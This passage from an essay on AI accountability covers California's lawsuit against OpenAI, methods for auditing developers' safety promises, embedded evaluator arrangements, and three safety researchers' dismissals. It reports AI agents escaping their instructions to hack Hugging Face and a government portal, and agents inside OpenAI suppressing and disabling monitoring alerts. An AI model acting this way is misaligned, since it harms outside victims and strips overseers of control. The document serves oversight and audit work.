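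Without a list of the cases and a definition of "lost control", an outsider can't tell how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent could escape its instructions without harming anyone outside the company. According to the state's account in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the admitted number is also higher than the total that OpenAI had disclosed or that outside researchers had found. If the complaint reports the admission correctly, anyone who counted these failures from public documents would have missed some.

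The state accuses OpenAI of withholding the details. It says the company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes this and cites a June attack on an Australian government portal for health statistics. Both accounts of the briefings could be true, since a company can hold many meetings and still refuse to hand over a full list.

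OpenAI's fullest public answer to the suit appears in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own models, so the complaint about being singled out is fair, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's statements about its tests were misleading.

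The state has also used OpenAI's openness against it. The Associated Press notes that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude it is safer to publish less, which would make their promises harder to check. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty.

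### What the state wants, and where the case stands

California is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests and develops its models. It also wants the company to return money or property acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. IBTimes UK reports that the penalty is $2,500 per defendant for each violation proven at trial.

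If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. An order to change its testing or surrender profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than a $400,000 penalty.

The complaint's caption cites two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. This is a little surprising, because the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies resembles the conduct SB 53 forbids, and that law's maximum penalty is far higher. However, SB 53 enforces a company's published framework for catastrophic risks, while the complaint refers to internal policies and a much wider range of public assurances. The state could still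 bring SB 53 into the case, because a claim of unlawful business practices can rest on the violation of another law. For now, the suit shouldn't count as an SB 53 enforcement action, let alone as confirmation of the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Little has happened publicly since the filing. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court has ruled on either claim.

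Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring. He also said that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account might be more useful than the verdict for measuring whether companies keep their promises. It could include the list of incidents, when staff learned of them and the policies in force at the time, none of which an outside researcher can get by searching public records. But Myrow points out that much of this depends on the case reaching trial, and OpenAI and the state could settle first.

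## Auditing from inside the company

Lawsuits can expose a company's records, but they are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong. An auditor the company lets in can read the same kinds of records while a model is still in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this work as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information".

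Public documents leave out much of what an auditor needs. From a system card, readers can't learn which tests the company abandoned, whether staff lowered the severity of a finding, or what the executives who approved the release had read. Brundage and colleagues add that companies sometimes don't name the outside evaluators they used, so readers can't ask them what they did.

Even an accurate published figure can mislead if it covers only released models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the recent acceleration in its models' progress at 1.7 times. METR later used internal data and got 1.9 times, which it said was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

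### Auditing one promise

A company might promise that outside experts will test the version of a model it releases, which sounds easy to check. The 2023 White House commitments were looser, since they called for independent experts to test major releases but didn't specify which version. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations on "early model checkpoints", which would satisfy the White House commitments but not the stricter promise.

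Suppose a company makes the stricter promise and launches a model on 22 May, after an outside team tested a version of it from 4 to 8 May. The auditor first has to find out whether that version is the one customers are using.

The most direct way is to compare a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights behind the testers' account with a hash of the weights now serving customers. If the hashes match, so do the weights. If they don't, the auditor needs an explanation, which may be innocent, because companies sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but a new system prompt, a looser filter or an extra tool changes what the product will do. The auditor therefore has to compare those settings too.

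An auditor without access to the weights can compare behaviour. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures of models for this purpose. A simple signature might record how often a model gives certain answers. Suppose the tested version answers "yes" to a particular question 30% of the time and the released version does so 40% of the time. With n replies from each, the standard error of the difference is:

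√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n] = √(0.45 / n)

With 50 replies from each version, the standard error of the gap is 9.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 replies from each, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the same gap is very unlikely to be chance. A real signature would use many questions. But a mismatch wouldn't show whether the weights or the settings had changed, and a change that affects only rare requests could still produce a match.

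The auditor then works through the other records:

- **Test dates.** Access logs show when the testers first and last used the model, and release records show when executives approved it. A test that finished after the approval can't have influenced it.
- **Instructions.** The contract and the written brief show what the company asked the testers to do and what it ruled out. A team that had permission to ask only about chemistry hasn't tested how the model behaves as an agent, even if the system card lists the team among the outside testers.
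- **Raw logs.** The auditor counts the attempts and grades a random sample again. If 300 replies that the testers counted as harmless all turn out to be harmless, the rule of three puts the share of such mistakes below about 1%.
- **Open findings.** The company's issue tracker shows which faults were still open on the day of approval and which ones staff had closed or downgraded. Interviews help here, because people often close a ticket without writing down why.
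- **Retests.** For each repair, the auditor finds out which version someone retested and whether that person worked for the company.
- **Sign-off.** The auditor compares the memo that the executives read with the testers' own report, and checks who accepted the remaining risk.

Now suppose the testers found a jailbreak, and engineers trained the model further on 12 May to block it. The version that shipped is then newer than the one the outsiders tested, and the verdict depends on what happened next:

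| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The outside team returned on 17 May and tested the launch version | Kept |
| Only the company's own staff tested the launch version | Broken |
| The company deleted the record of which version the team tested, or refuses to show it | Not verifiable |

In the second case, the company might object that the two versions were nearly identical, as OpenAI did about its checkpoints in 2025. The auditor should report that argument and any evidence for it, but the promise was about the released model. Under the third verdict, the company may have kept its promise, but readers should know that the company can't or won't prove it.

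The open findings and the memo don't affect the verdict, because the company promised only a test. It could keep this promise and still launch with every fault in place. An auditor who noticed this gap would need to report it separately.

Public evidence can partly show whether outsiders tested the model that shipped. METR reports that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. This is good evidence that METR tested the model that shipped. But METR used both versions through an API, a connection to OpenAI's own computers, so it depended on OpenAI to say which model was answering. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and "final launch candidate" models. A launch candidate can still change before launch, so an auditor would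 want the fingerprints in this case too.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

All these checks assume the company's records are genuine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an auditor has verified and how much the auditor has taken on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, the models' written reasoning, some internal documents |
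| 2: moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across several departments |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any area of concern |
| 4: very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, enough to detect active deception |

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and confirm that a company has seriously tried to comply, but they are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An audit of the promise about outside testing would need roughly Level 2, because it relies on decision records and interviews. A verdict of "kept" would mean that the records match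 what staff said, and the auditor would still have to assume that nobody had forged them.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true, for example because the company has updated the model. They propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States.

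The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit lab Transluce, all of which have since agreed to assess OpenAI. These organisations would gain work and influence if auditing became standard, though the paper notes that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim. The proposals mostly apply established practice from finance and aviation, so their merit doesn't depend much on who made them.

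### The assessors who got in

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let several organisations work on their premises or with their internal data. METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot at OpenAI, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In October Anthropic gave a separate METR team much wider access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

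On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. The thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Subject | Time | Access and interviews | Limits on publication |
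|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring of AI agents | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary only |
| METR at Anthropic, first study | How much AI speeds up research | 12 August to 29 October | Data on training and unreleased models, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Announced 15 October | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval; redactions in limited categories |
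| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months | Agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, a large number of transcripts | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

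METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

METR's new work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR can sample snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within it. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of monitoring.

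Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, and those researchers are the main audience for its work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it isn't an audit in the sense of checking OpenAI's claims for outsiders.

Anthropic sorts its assessors into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only assessor in the highest tier, where Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with assessors as they would with colleagues.

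Some of the internal records that auditors can see from inside a company are weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up isn't the same as a whole company's. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

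### The September pledge and the November terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than the November agreements provide. On 12 September Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

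Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's team can interview only people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. Reading Slack would help in a similar way. In the Hugging Face case, for instance, the messages staff sent each other after the June alert could show whether they understood the danger.

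In October, METR had said that for experiments on unreleased models it would ideally have access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee who studies the same questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI or the assessors have published most of the terms it criticizes.

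OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

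A company could reasonably start with a limited pilot, but that doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well satisfy the Accord, which is vague about what an auditor must see.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a company can offer far more. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic announced these terms a month before OpenAI announced its own, so OpenAI had an example to follow.

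Altman's pledge is broken if it applied to this first phase, but it is too early to judge if he meant that OpenAI would fulfill it eventually. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### Who pays, and who chooses the questions

Financial audits paid for by the audited company have repeatedly failed. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for research into alternatives to payment by the audited company.

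METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce isn't taking a fee for its pilot either, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace.

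Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assessors still depend on the companies for access.

This dependence hasn't always stopped METR from criticizing a company. In May METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research. METR found serious weaknesses, including a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic gave METR more access in the following months. That is encouraging, though other companies might react differently to a bad review.

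An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it examines also has a reason to avoid offending that company. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know about the talks.

The choice of questions can influence an assessment as much as money does. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims:

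- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These are good claims to test because evidence could disprove any of them. But Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, models and periods, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains. A serious fault outside those limits could go unnoticed.

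Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness". A company runs many models, including research models and versions for particular customers, so an auditor can be right about the best-known model and miss a more dangerous one. METR can set priorities within OpenAI's largest training run, but not in the company's smaller runs. An auditor should at least get a list of all the models and runs, and be able to choose some to examine without the company's advice.

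OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who will work on its premises. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible. But it could also use this power to keep out an awkward critic, so it should have to give the assessor a reason for each refusal.

### What companies may hide

According to CNA, companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. That worry is understandable, since METR's first study at Anthropic began on 12 August 2026, the day after its pilot at OpenAI ended. Even if different people do the work, each company is trusting METR not to share what it learns with the other.

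During the pilot, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarize it. These measures let an assessor see more without taking copies away, but they don't determine what the assessor may tell the public.

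In its study at Anthropic, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic used its right to redact, and Infobae reports that, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes another METR statement, which says that "some of the key findings" behind those conclusions were missing. The two descriptions differ on how much was removed, but either way outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

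Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted this criticism. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the exact causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is serious, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence of how fast its research is moving. It would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic had decided which details were too dangerous to publish.

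METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR acknowledged in the summary that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

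In the OpenAI pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. This limited readers' ability to tell when evidence was missing and to trust the conclusion less as a result.

Most of the later terms are better in this respect. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it refused. The embedded METR team at Anthropic can describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

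Transluce's agreement has another large gap, though. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the kind of model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors could act on a warning that the public never sees.

A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the risk report that METR criticized in May. But that report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic hadn't published in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR didn't assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate. An assessor's report should therefore state what evidence is missing from the public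 version, which a count of redactions won't show.

McCandlish says the study of Anthropic's research speed began well before the company's embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. The study's heavy redactions therefore don't show how well the October terms work. Those terms limit redactions to categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If METR's first report under them contained the kind of evidence Anthropic removed in November, that would be a good sign.

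### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inside auditors depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had disclosed or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

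Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' open letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang warned that other employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

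OpenAI, by contrast, says an investigation uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

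The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, and it may have legal and privacy reasons not to. The researchers may have both broken a real rule and been inconvenient critics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal's first report didn't link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation. That link comes mainly from Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him.

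The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to assessors whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Under Apollo's terms, an unapproved employee who approaches the team with a concern also can't discuss it in any depth before OpenAI hears about it. Employees who most fear retaliation are probably the least likely to accept that condition.

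The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI says it agrees with all three recommendations. Their letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules could specify what information staff may share, give them a confidential way to reach an embedded assessor, and protect anyone who follows the rules in good faith. An auditor could then check a later dismissal against the rules in force at the time.
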